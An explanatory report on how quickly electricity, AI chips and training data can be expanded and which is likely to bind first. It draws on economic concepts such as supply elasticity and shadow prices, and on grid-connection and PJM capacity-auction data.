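# How fast energy, compute and training data for AI can be expanded, and which is likely to run short first

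## The three inputs and what it means for one to bind

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as the language models behind ChatGPT depend on three main inputs: electricity, computing hardware and data. Power companies, turbine makers and grid operators provide the electricity, and a handful of chip designers and factories provide the hardware. The data comes from the public web, publishers, paid experts and, increasingly, AI models themselves. AI developers spend heavily on all three, but some take much longer to expand than others, and a developer who lacks one input gets little use out of the rest. How fast AI can expand therefore depends on which supply falls behind, and that may be a different input next year than over the next decade.

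### What the inputs do

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers and the rules for calculating with them. During training, the model predicts each successive piece of a text, and a training program adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. The pieces are called tokens, and each is roughly three quarters of an English word. Developers also have models practise on tasks paired with a check on the result, which they call training environments. After training, the numbers stay fixed and the model answers users, a stage called inference.

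Data matters mostly in training, where it determines what the model can learn. In inference, the only new data is the user's request and any attached documents. Training does not use data up. A developer can train on the same page twice, and a rival can train on it too, whereas a chip serves one job at a time and electricity can be used only once.

In both stages, most of the arithmetic is done on accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs that perform huge numbers of calculations in parallel. Researchers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), training a recent leading model takes around 10²⁶ FLOP, and a chatbot's reply takes around 10¹⁴. On those figures, a trillion replies need as much calculation as one such training run. That is a thousand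 replies for each of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users, so inference adds significantly to the demand for chips.

Electricity runs the accelerators, the servers and networks around them, and the equipment that cools them. There is no way to do without it, even temporarily. If the grid cannot deliver enough power, the expensive chips sit in warehouses, as the research group Epoch AI observes in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

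One modest training run illustrates all three inputs. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open language model from Switzerland, whose larger version trained on 15 trillion tokens and used 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developers estimate that 4,096 accelerators could complete this training in about 90 days, and that the computing modules would use about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

The final training run uses only part of the compute needed to develop a model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports about 2 million accelerator-hours for the successor model's main training and an allocation of 9 million for the whole project. Among commercial developers, Ostrovsky estimates that final training runs account for less than a quarter of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest goes to experiments, abandoned approaches and models that are never released.

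### Rates, amounts and the H100

Watts and watt-hours are easy to confuse. A watt measures the rate of electricity use, like the speed of a car, and a watt-hour measures the amount used, like the distance the car covers. A gigawatt is a billion watts, and a gigawatt-hour is the energy used in one hour at that rate. The Apertus estimate assumes 560 watts for each module, so 4,096 modules draw about 2.3 megawatts (million watts), which over 90 days comes to the 5 gigawatt-hours. For comparison, the city of Seattle uses about 9 million megawatt-hours a year, or one gigawatt on average, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

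Both units matter, but for a data centre the gigawatts are usually harder to get. Capacity is the most a generator can produce under given conditions, as the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) explains in *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?* American power plants generated about 4,429 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, by EIA figures, an average of about 506 gigawatts. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of how far training could grow by 2030 put their total capacity at around 1,200 gigawatts, more than twice that average. Much of the difference is unavailable to a data centre that runs day and night, because solar panels produce nothing at night and the grid needs a reserve for the hottest afternoons.

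Power figures also depend on where the power is measured. An Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, is rated at 700 watts, but the Epoch AI analysis counts 1,700 watts per chip after including its share of servers, networking and cooling. Multiplying the chip's rating by the number of chips therefore leaves out more than half of the power. An AI data centre with a gigawatt of IT capacity has a billion watts available for its computers, but the whole site needs about 1.2 gigawatts to cover cooling and other overheads.

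In computing, FLOP measures the amount of calculation and FLOP/s measures the speed. To add up chips of different speeds, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format now common in AI, by that of an H100. The result for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

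These speeds are theoretical. At its rated 16-bit speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a single H100 would take some 214 years to do the Apertus calculation, but the developers estimate about 1,000 chip-years for chips of the same generation, with overheads included. H100-equivalents are also a less reliable measure for inference, because the speed of a reply depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents remain the best common unit for hardware, but they can understate what newer chips do for users.

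### Lead time, elasticity and Marshall's fish

Two measures describe how supply responds to money. Lead time is the time from committing money to a project until it delivers usable output. Supply elasticity is the percentage rise in the quantity supplied for each one per cent rise in price, over a stated period. If the price of a component rises by 10 per cent and its makers ship 5 per cent more within a year, the one-year elasticity is 0.5. The period matters because the same component might have an elasticity near zero over a month and above two over a decade.

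The idea that supply depends on the time allowed goes back to the English economist Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890), which uses the fish market as an example. On a given day, the market can sell only what the boats have landed, and the price moves with the weather. In the short run, suppliers can only work existing equipment harder. If a cattle disease makes meat scarce for a year or two, sailors stay home to fish because prices are high, and owners send out old boats and even vessels not meant for fishing. The catch rises, at a higher cost. In the long run, suppliers can add capacity. If people permanently lose their taste for meat, there is time to build boats and train crews, and fish may end up costing no more than before, or even less if they remain plentiful.

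Lynne Kiesling applies the scheme to AI in Knowledge Problem's *Data Center Electricity Use II*. When new data centres arrive, a power company can at first only buy electricity from neighbouring regions or run its less efficient peaking plants, the equivalent of the old boats. New plants and lines come later. She estimates that a data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, while new electricity infrastructure in the United States takes up to 10 or even 20 years, so the power supply can still be in its short run when the data centre is finished.

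Marshall saw this difficulty too, and refused to draw a sharp line between the two periods. He remarked in a note that a printing trade can add presses much faster than skilled compositors, and added that a complete long run must also leave time for the suppliers' suppliers to adjust. Accelerators have a long chain of suppliers. More chips need more factories, and those factories need more of the machines that print circuits on silicon. A single Dutch company makes the most advanced of these machines.

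The elasticity of supply depends on more than lead times. Companies decide whether to build new capacity based on the price they expect over the life of a plant, and today's price is only a rough guide to that. According to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which Kiesling cites, makers of electrical equipment hesitate to expand because the surge in orders may last only a few years. Kiesling also argues that regulation keeps many electricity prices from reflecting scarcity at all. If so, suppliers and customers have little reason to adjust when electricity is scarce. Prices may also take a while to fall to their long-run level. Marshall noted from the history of wartime goods such as saltpetre and hemp that a price can stay high for years if demand keeps growing faster than supply.

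### When an input binds

A knife needs one blade and one handle. A workshop with 100 blades and 60 handles can make 60 knives, and one more handle would allow another knife, while more blades would add nothing. Handles are the binding input, meaning the one that limits total output now, so that more of the others would add little or nothing. With 50 more handles, the workshop would have 110 and could make 100 knives, and blades would bind instead. An input binds at a particular time and in a particular quantity, and it need not be the most expensive or the slowest to make.

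The example also shows why a scarce input can fetch a surprisingly high price. If the workshop has spare blades, an extra handle is worth the full price of a knife to it, regardless of what the wood cost. Economists call this value the handle's shadow price. An owner of accelerators who lacks only the electricity to run them values extra electricity in much the same way.

Marshall considered a case of this kind, in which a strike by plasterers holds up house building. Plasterers' wages can rise steeply if builders cannot do without plaster, people badly want houses, and plastering is a small part of what a house costs. Even a 50 per cent rise in their pay would barely change the price of a house. Electricity is somewhat similar for AI because, as Ostrovsky points out, energy costs little compared with the hardware. A developer who can afford the chips can usually afford a higher price for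 power, but enough power may not be available.

Real inputs are needed in less fixed proportions than blades and handles. Marshall's builders could put less plaster in each house, and AI developers can also use less of a scarce input. A developer short of power can spread the same training run over more months on fewer chips. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the calculations done per watt. Such substitutions ease a shortage, but each has a drawback or a limit. For example, Epoch AI thought training runs of more than a year were unlikely, because developers would want to start again with better methods.

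### One buyer and the whole world

During the plasterers' strike, a builder can hire as many plasterers as he likes by offering higher wages, but he draws them away from some other builder, whose houses stand unfinished. Supply is elastic for one builder even though the town's total supply is nearly fixed.

Much of the confusion about AI's inputs comes from mixing up these two elasticities. When a rich company secures chips or power in a hurry, it shows that money can move supply to a particular buyer. This is weaker evidence than it seems that money can increase the total supply. Other buyers often visibly lose out. Fortune (2026), for example, describes startups and small firms struggling to get chips at current prices. Renting adds to the confusion because a developer can gain computing power overnight by hiring machines that already exist. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026)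 counts the computing power that companies use separately from what they own.

The AI industry as a whole is an intermediate case between a single company and the world, and it can outbid other industries for inputs. The makers of memory for AI chips also supply phones, cars and game consoles, and Epoch AI reports that demand from AI pushed up prices for all of them in 2025. Electricity works similarly. *On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks* (Crampes and Estache, 2026) models data centres entering a power market and finds that existing customers are likely to be worse off in the short run. So AI's supply of an input can grow for a time even when the world's does not, as long as other users give up some of theirs and governments allow it.

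### Slow inputs and early orders

A long lead time does not by itself make an input scarce. Suppose the wood for knife handles has to dry for five years. A workshop that set aside enough wood five years ago has all it needs today. But if orders for knives suddenly double, no amount of money will produce more dry wood until another five years have passed. Lead time is how long a change of plan takes to affect supply, so this year's supply depends on decisions made long before.

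For this reason forecasting matters as much as engineering. Santiago Gallino, who teaches operations at the Wharton School, argued in May 2026 that when lead times are long and demand is uncertain, the decisive choice is how much capacity to build, which is made years before anyone places an order. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI similarly argued that a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get far more electricity by planning three to five years ahead.

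Large technology companies have reserved power contracts and places in equipment makers' order books, which Gallino says creates a barrier that latecomers will struggle to overcome however much capital they have. If equipment makers' output stays the same, these reservations only determine who gets it. Total supply grows when the equipment makers expand ahead of demand, which they may misjudge. If demand falls short, Gallino warns, electricity customers could be paying for the unused plants for decades.

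## How to compare inputs measured in different units

Power companies plan in gigawatts, chipmakers in accelerators, and data suppliers in tokens or tasks. Comparing 10 gigawatts of power with 5 million accelerators requires converting one into the units of the other. If the accelerators are H100s, which use 1,700 watts each with overheads, 10 gigawatts can run about 5.9 million of them, so chips are scarcer than power in this case. Most tools for comparing inputs are refined versions of this conversion.

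### The smaller of two ceilings

The simplest rule treats chips and power like the blades and handles of a knife:

running compute = the smaller of (chips installed) and (power connected ÷ power per chip)

Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and a 150-megawatt connection. The connection can power about 88,000 of the chips, so the other 12,000 sit idle. One more megawatt would power another 588 chips, while another thousand chips would also sit idle.

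*Position* (2026), a paper on the energy efficiency of inference, works out the same rule in tokens per second. The chip ceiling is the site's calculations per second divided by the calculations each token takes. The power ceiling is the watts that reach the computers divided by the joules each token takes (a joule is one watt for one second). Output is the smaller of the two ceilings, multiplied by a utilisation factor that allows for gaps between requests and similar losses. The paper puts this factor at 0.3 to 0.7 in practice.

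Dividing a site's power supply in watts by the number of calculations its chips can perform per second gives the joules available per calculation. If this is more than the work requires, the site is short of chips, and if it is less, the site is short of power.

*Position* recommends using the speed that a site achieves in practice for this test, because the chips' rated speed can make a site look much shorter of power than it is. A model with 65 billion adjustable numbers needs about 130 billion calculations per token, so an H100 at its rated 10¹⁵ calculations a second could in theory produce about 7,700 tokens a second. In one setup that the paper lists, each token takes about 3.5 joules, so the chip's 700 watts cover only 200 tokens a second. More electricity would not close this gap, because a chip doing this work often waits for data from its memory and never gets near its rated speed.

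Fixed proportions are a short-run approximation, as *Position* acknowledges, since developers eventually change their software. In the paper's figures, storing a model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the energy per token from about 3.5 to 1.2 joules, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies. Such improvements often raise both ceilings, so output can grow while the same input still limits it.

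Training data is not in the rule because inference needs almost none. It would be a third limit on training, though a less strict one, because developers can partly make up for missing data with more compute.

### How long a surplus lasts

The rule describes a single moment, and looking ahead takes growth rates. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, calculate AI's electricity use as the amount of computation multiplied by the energy per computation. It follows that:

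growth factor of power needed = growth factor of compute ÷ growth factor of energy efficiency

A growth factor of 2.5 means that a quantity multiplies by 2.5 in a year. The example below is illustrative, but its figures for growth in computing power and hardware efficiency are close to real ones. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and its *AI energy use* puts the improvement in hardware efficiency at roughly 40 per cent a year. The power needed then grows by a factor of 2.5 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.8. Suppose that connected power starts with a surplus of 20 per cent and grows by a factor of 1.5.

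| Year | Power needed | Power connected | Share of compute that can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 | 100% |
| 1 | 179 | 180 | 100% |
| 2 | 319 | 270 | 85% |
| 3 | 569 | 405 | 71% |

The power surplus runs out in about a year. This time is the logarithm of the starting ratio (1.2) divided by the logarithm of the ratio between the two growth factors (1.79 ÷ 1.5). By the third year, more than a quarter of the chips have no power.

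Small changes in the growth rates change this answer a lot. If connected power grew by a factor of 1.7 instead of 1.5, the surplus would last 3.7 years. If efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.3, the historical rate that Kim and colleagues cite, the surplus would last about nine months. By contrast, doubling the starting surplus to 40 per cent would add less than a year. A forecast of the year in which power runs short therefore depends on accurate growth rates, and few people know those to within 10 per cent.

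The identity fits past data fairly well. In a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year and their power requirements doubled every year. This implies that efficiency improved by a factor of 1.25 a year, slightly less than the estimates for hardware alone.

Only new chips are more efficient, and old ones go on using as much power as before. At a steady growth rate this does not matter, because new chips quickly outnumber old ones. If capacity grows 2.5-fold in a year, 60 per cent of it is less than a year old.

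The choice of power figure matters more. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres but has difficulty getting it to them. If so, the comparison should use the power available at sites that can house the chips rather than national generation. Figures for the largest site can also mislead. Its capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, but the total for all AI data centres may grow at a different rate.

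A Stanford calculator, described on its page as a toy for teaching, shows how leaving out efficiency can mislead a comparison. It takes the annual growth rates of several inputs, including 45 per cent for chip production and 15 per cent for energy, and treats the lowest as the overall growth rate, which makes energy the bottleneck. But if efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, 15 per cent more power can support 61 per cent more compute, and chips would limit growth before power did. The calculator also ignores any surplus of an input at the start.

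Over several decades, electricity demand depends on whether efficiency keeps up with demand for computing. In most of Kim and colleagues' scenarios for the United States, demand for AI computing grows 2.5 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income, far slower than in the recent boom. When they also assume that data-centre performance doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, electricity demand falls to levels they consider implausibly low.

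### Estimating supply elasticity

Growth rates describe what supply has done, and elasticity describes how it responds to price. With two prices and two quantities, economists often use the midpoint formula, which measures each change against the average of its start and end values:

elasticity = [(Q₂ − Q₁) ÷ (Q₂ + Q₁)] ÷ [(P₂ − P₁) ÷ (P₂ + P₁)]

If the price of a transformer part rises from $100 to $120 over a year and deliveries rise from 1,000 to 1,100, the midpoint formula gives a one-year elasticity of 0.52. This formula is preferable because it gives the same result when the change is reversed, whereas ordinary percentages give 0.50 for the rise and 0.55 for the reverse.

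In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), an economic model of AI and employment, the quantity of compute supplied equals the scale of the infrastructure multiplied by the price raised to the power of the elasticity. To double the compute supplied, the price has to quadruple if the elasticity is 0.5, but rise by only 41 per cent if it is 2.

The same equation shows how the midpoint formula can fail. Quantity can rise because the price went up, but also because the infrastructure grew or the technology improved, even if the price didn't change. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, according to Epoch AI. The price per unit of performance has therefore fallen enormously, while sales have soared. The formula would give a negative elasticity, wrongly implying that manufacturers made more chips because the price per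 unit of performance fell.

Long contracts also make it unclear which price to use. If the price for immediate delivery of the transformer part doubles to $200, but four fifths of deliveries go to customers with old contracts at $100, the average price is $120. The elasticity is 0.52, as before, using the average price, but only 0.14 using the $200 price. Neither price is quite right, because manufacturers plan new capacity around the prices they expect.

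Price caps can make supply look very elastic. If a regulator lets a price rise by only 1 per cent while the quantity grows by 5 per cent, the calculated elasticity is about 5, even if the queue of unserved customers has doubled. Prices can also move before quantities do, and an elasticity calculated at that point would be close to zero. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that utilities in some regions pay generators a reservation fee based on forecast demand, so projected AI demand can raise household bills straight away.

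Finally, suppliers sometimes ration their output instead of charging as much as they could. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) argues that companies cannot grow simply by spending more when the supply of chips and memory is physically limited. If a manufacturer keeps its list price but lengthens its delivery time from three months to twelve, the price change is zero and the formula gives no result. Lead times and queue lengths are better evidence in such a market.

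### What one more unit is worth

An input's shadow price is the value of the extra output that one more unit makes possible, minus the cost of any other inputs the buyer still has to pay for to produce that output. It measures scarcity even when market prices do not reflect it. Because shadow prices are expressed in money, a megawatt can be compared directly with a chip.

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) puts the cost of the chips in a leading data centre at roughly ten times the cost of the power. If a block of computing takes $100 worth of chips and $10 worth of electricity, and sells for $150, a company planning a new site could pay up to $50 for the electricity before it lost money, which is five times the normal price. If chips were the scarce input instead, the company could pay up to $140 for them, only 1.4 times the normal price. Like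 the plasterers in Marshall's example, whose wages are a small part of the cost of a house, electricity is a small part of the cost of computing, and tripling its price would raise the total by only 18 per cent.

A company whose chips stand idle would pay even more. It has already spent the $100, so it could pay up to $150 for the electricity, or 15 times the normal price.

Real figures suggest that the gap can be even wider. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) projects an electricity bill of about $23 billion for AI in the United States in 2028, at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimates that one gigawatt of computing can bring in $100 billion a year in inference revenue. That is about $11 per kilowatt-hour, roughly 160 times the electricity price in the projection. This estimate is best read as an upper limit, because not every developer can sell that much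 and prices would fall if all of them tried.

SemiAnalysis also estimates that a power plant for a one-gigawatt site without a grid connection costs about $5 billion and that gross margins on inference exceed 90 per cent. On those numbers, paying double for the plant is worthwhile if it starts up about three weeks sooner. Even with a tenth of the revenue, the extra $5 billion would pay for itself if it saved seven months.

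A high shadow price does not guarantee high profits for the input's supplier. A regulated power company may have to sell at its usual rate, so customers wait in line and the extra value goes to those served first. The shadow price also falls to zero once another input becomes the limiting one.

Data is harder to value in this way. A new dataset's value depends on how much it improves a model, which developers often learn only after training on it. They can also reuse the dataset in later models, so its value builds up over years.

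### GATE and the cost of building quickly

The fixed-proportions rule takes the supply of each input as given, but suppliers can often deliver more if someone pays them to hurry. Economists represent this with adjustment costs, which make each unit more expensive the faster the total grows.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the world economy, applies the idea to compute. Its equation can be written as:

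annual cost = (Q ÷ H) × [(1 + a × r)^χ − 1] ÷ (χ × a)

Q is the existing stock of compute and H is the computing power a dollar buys when there is no rush, so Q ÷ H is what the whole stock would cost at that price. The build rate r is the compute added in a year as a fraction of the stock. The exponent χ controls how steeply costs rise, and the timescale a, in years, controls how soon they start rising. GATE uses χ = 4 (range 3 to 5) and a = 2 years (range 1 to 4).

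With these values, adding half the stock in a year costs (2⁴ − 1) ÷ 8, or about 1.9 times the unhurried value of the whole stock. Adding as much as the whole stock costs (3⁴ − 1) ÷ 8, or 10 times that value. Doubling the build rate therefore multiplies the total cost by 5.3 and the cost per unit by about 2.7. Moving either the exponent or the timescale to an end of its range changes the 5.3 to between 3.7 and 7.8.

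The equation also implies a supply elasticity, calculated from the cost of the last unit built, of about 0.67 at the slower rate and 0.5 at the faster one. Supply therefore responds less to price as the industry speeds up.

These parameters rest on thin evidence. The timescale comes from a study of 635 chip factory projects, which took between 1.6 and 2.2 years on average from construction to production, depending on the region. The exponent is an assumption: GATE uses 2 for ordinary capital, and its developers judged that the supply chain for AI chips must be considerably harder to expand. (The paper also remarks that, with an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year, investing 100 per cent of the stock's value in a year loses about 70 per cent to adjustment costs. The equation gives a loss of about 27 per cent.)

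Recent experience suggests that the default values are too pessimistic, at least for growth that suppliers can foresee. Epoch AI counted 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity over a year, which corresponds to a continuous build rate of about 96 per cent of the stock per year. That is close to the faster case above, in which compute costs ten times its unhurried price. GATE starts from an H100 price of about $30,000, so the equation would put the price of an H100-equivalent near $300,000. Actual chips still cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and the newer ones do the work of several H100s. One likely reason for the gap is that manufacturers had expanded in advance, whereas the cost in GATE depends only on the current rate of building.

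For the same reason, *GATE* has no strict waiting times, so a planner in the model who pays enough can have any amount of compute in the next period. In reality, no amount of money can get a factory built by next month, because the construction steps have to follow one another and money can shorten them only so far.

The model has no separate limit for grid connections either. It limits total computing according to how much heat the Earth can shed, but the default cap is many orders of magnitude above today's level. It leaves out data, and its developers warn that this could make its forecasts of automation too optimistic if data runs short while compute is abundant.

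### Data and research compute as possible bottlenecks

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) fills some of these gaps with a model of how AI systems could speed up AI research. In it, data and training compute both contribute to an AI system's capabilities. Better algorithms depend on human researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that help with the research.

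Each link has an elasticity, which here means the percentage rise in output from 1 per cent more of an input. If inputs had to be used in fixed proportions, the elasticity would be one for the input that limits output and zero for all the others. Values in between mean that developers can partly replace one input with another. Because elasticities have no units, we can use them to compare data with compute without converting tokens into gigawatts.

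Hardly anyone has measured them. Cunningham and colleagues cite several papers that predict a lack of high-quality data will hold back progress, and one that predicts no such shortage because most new algorithms make better use of existing data. They also report an inconclusive attempt to measure how far compute for experiments can replace human researchers.

The most elaborate version of the model lets revenue from AI pay for more compute and data. It assumes that a 1 per cent rise in economic output increases the yearly additions to each by 1 per cent. This treats compute and data as equally responsive to money, even though a developer can license a dataset in weeks and a data centre has to wait years for power.

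## Power from the grid: plants, lines, transformers and connection queues

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match at every moment, and each line can carry only so much power before it overheats. A data centre that uses as much power as a city can disrupt this balance and overload lines, so grid operators study every large request before connecting it. New power plants go through similar studies. These studies and the construction that follows them take up most of the years that a data centre waits for power.

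### A one-gigawatt request

Works in Progress describes what happens when a developer applies for one gigawatt, slightly less than the planned peak of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. The grid operator first simulates the grid at peak demand with the new customer added, to see which lines and transformers would overload, and estimates the cost of upgrading them. If the developer goes ahead, the operator works out the physical connection and quotes a second price. The developer then signs an agreement, and the utility starts the upgrades.

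The median power plant that signed a connection agreement in 2023 had applied 34 months earlier. Data centres go through a similar process in a separate queue, at a speed that varies by region. In the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central United States, the connection study can take as few as 90 days if the customer brings its own new power plant, according to *FERC's Bold Move on Large Loads* in the newsletter 1point5c.

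Much of the delay comes from applications that developers later withdraw. Applying costs little, so developers file speculative requests, sometimes for the same project in several places. Works in Progress reports that developers have withdrawn 72 per cent of the requests submitted since 2000. A withdrawal can force the operator to redo other applicants' studies, because the abandoned project was expected to pay for certain upgrades. In one extreme case, a new study raised a wind farm's bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating. Operators now demand larger deposits and study applications in groups to reduce the effect of each withdrawal, but the backlog has kept growing.

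The site also needs large transformers, which step down the voltage from long-distance lines, and switchgear, which cuts off faulty circuits. In mid-2025 Wood Mackenzie put the average delivery time for a large power transformer in the United States at 128 weeks, about two and a half years. If the existing lines cannot carry the extra load, the utility has to build new ones. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in its 2025 report *Energy and AI* that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. The last step, energising, is short by comparison. Engineers test the equipment and then raise the load in stages as the servers arrive.

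| Stage | Approximate duration | What can run at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Studies and agreement | 3 months to 3 years | Data-centre construction, equipment orders |
| Transformers and switchgear | 2.5 years for a large transformer | Studies, if the developer orders early |
| New transmission line, if needed | 4 to 8 years | Data-centre construction, equipment orders |
| Energising | Weeks to months | Installation of more servers |

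If the studies take 34 months and the transformers take 30, a developer who orders transformers after signing the agreement receives them 64 months after applying. A developer who orders them on the day of the application receives them before the agreement is ready, but could end up owning transformers with nowhere to connect them. Ordering early does not help much where the site needs a new line, because three years of studies and four years of line construction add up to seven years. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, published by the think tank CSIS in early 2025, also reports waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia.

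A data centre takes only about two years to build. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50 to 60 per cent of data-centre projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedule their owners hope for (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*).

### How long new power plants take

A grid connection is of little use if the region lacks the power plants to serve it. The median American plant that started operating in 2025 had applied for a grid connection five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research that Osmonbekov cites. In 2005, the median was less than 20 months.

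The cause of the wait depends on the type of plant. A gas plant can take as little as a year to build, but CSIS estimated in early 2025 that a plant whose turbines were ordered then would be unlikely to run before 2030. Solar farms and batteries are quick to build, so the connection process accounts for more of their lead time. Wind farms often have the added problem that the windiest regions, such as the Great Plains, have too few transmission lines.

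Nuclear power can add little before the 2030s. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of a closed 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which CSIS expected to restart in 2028. Only two other closed reactors, totaling about 1,400 megawatts, were candidates for a restart, because the owners of the rest had dismantled too much. Improvements to working reactors could add about 3 gigawatts. Developers of several new reactor designs aim to finish their first plants around 2030, but CSIS doesn't expect significant power from them until the mid-2030s.

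Types of power plant also differ in how much of their rated capacity is available when supply is tightest. Grid operators plan for those hours and count each plant at the share they can expect then. In the figures CSIS took from PJM, the largest US grid operator, this share was 95 per cent for nuclear, 84 for coal, 78 for gas, 34 for onshore wind and 13 for solar. Covering one gigawatt of extra demand at such times therefore takes about 1.3 gigawatts of gas plants or 7.7 gigawatts of solar panels. The record 30 gigawatts of solar that Americans installed in 2024 counted for only about 4. Batteries increase solar's contribution by storing midday power for the evening.

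The quickest way to have more capacity is to keep old plants open. In 2023 forecasters expected owners to close 70 to 100 gigawatts of coal plants by 2035, but many utilities have since postponed closures. Each postponement lets new plants serve new customers instead of replacing old capacity. However, 70 per cent of the coal fleet is at least 40 years old, so CSIS expects closures to accelerate again in the mid-2030s.

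Texas shows how fast supply can grow where connections are quick. Its grid operator, ERCOT, lets a plant connect before the network upgrades are complete if the plant agrees to cut its output when lines are full. Texas had almost no batteries in 2020 and 8.6 gigawatts of them by October 2025, while its peak solar output rose from 4 to almost 30 gigawatts. Other operators offer similar terms, but applicants for 87 per cent of the capacity in their queues choose the slower, guaranteed connection, according to Works in Progress. These grids pay plants for being available at peak times only if they have a guaranteed connection.

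### Why turbine and transformer makers expand cautiously

Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines. Worldwide orders rose 70 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. In December 2025, GE Vernova expected to end the year with about 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations. It planned to produce 20 gigawatts a year by mid-2026 and 24 by 2028, so a new customer would be behind three to four years of production. The planned increase in output is small compared with the rise in worldwide orders.

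The companies have reason to be careful. American power companies added more than 220 gigawatts of gas plants between 2001 and 2005. Demand did not keep up, and several owners of the new plants, including Mirant and Calpine, went bankrupt. Another slump followed in the 2010s, and in December 2017 GE announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business. With a full order book, a manufacturer can also charge more without building a new factory.

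Today's demand is also hard to verify. By October 2025, data centres had asked to connect 143.5 gigawatts to the Texas grid, whose record demand was about 86 gigawatts. David Rosner, a member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), warned in June 2026 that projects that are never built lead to double counting and misleading market signals. A turbine maker that took the Texas figure at face value would plan for the state's electricity use to more than double.

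Transformer makers face the same uncertainty and the added difficulty of building large units to order. AI data centres also need new kinds of electrical equipment. The IEA reports that the power density of AI servers increased 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and expects it to increase another fourfold by 2027, which will be a challenge for makers of transformers and power electronics.

### What PJM's auctions show about supply and price

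PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in all or parts of 13 states and the District of Columbia, an area that includes Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market. It holds auctions to make sure it has enough power plants. Companies offer to keep capacity available in a future year at a price per megawatt per day, and large customers can also offer to cut their use. Old and new plants receive the same price, so a shortage raises the income of every plant in the region.

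PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives prices and supply for the past decade. The supply column below shows the rated capacity of all resources in the region, including those outside the auction.

| Delivery year | Auction held | Price per MW-day | Total supply (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | December 2022 | $28.92 | 202,377 |
| 2025/26 | July 2024 | $269.92 | 195,853 |
| 2026/27 | July 2025 | $329.17 (cap) | 196,650 |
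| 2027/28 | December 2025 | $333.44 (cap) | 200,994 |
| 2028/29 | July 2026 | $325.00 (cap) | 202,288 |

The price rose more than ninefold in July 2024, when supply had shrunk and PJM had begun to count plants more strictly. It has since stayed at a cap that PJM introduced, together with a price floor, in coordination with the governors of its states. The response from builders has been weak. According to PJM, the July 2025 auction attracted nearly 2,700 megawatts of new capacity, while forecast peak demand rose by more than 5,400 megawatts. The next two auctions attracted only 774 and 525 megawatts.

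In December 2025, PJM missed its reserve target for the first time since the auctions began in 2007. It missed again in July 2026, by 6,831 megawatts, even though it accepted 99 per cent of the capacity on offer. The target is a 20 per cent margin above peak demand, enough to limit shortages to about one day in ten years. PJM secured 14.7 per cent. PJM (2026) points out that the shortfall raises the risk of shortages but does not make them certain.

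These figures give a rough estimate of supply elasticity. When sellers prepared their offers for the July 2024 auction, the latest price was $29 and total supply was 195,853 megawatts. Two years later the price was $325 and supply was 202,288 megawatts. By the midpoint formula, supply rose 3.2 per cent and the price 167 per cent, so the two-year elasticity is about 0.02. At that elasticity, doubling the price would bring in 1.4 per cent more capacity. The last three auctions brought in about 4,000 megawatts of new capacity, or 3 per cent of the total that PJM buys, which gives a similar estimate.

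This probably overstates how much builders responded to the price, because many of the new plants had joined the queue long before the price rose. But the elasticity should be much larger over five or ten years, since a gas plant ordered in July 2024 could not have been ready for any of these auctions. PJM also held the latest auction only 23 months before the delivery year, instead of the usual three years or more, which ruled out slower projects.

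The table uses rated capacity throughout. Using the capacity that PJM bought would give a very different and misleading result. Between the last two auctions, that capacity rose by 3,733 megawatts while the price fell 2.5 per cent, which implies an elasticity of about −1. But much of the increase came from PJM counting existing gas plants at a higher share of their rated capacity.

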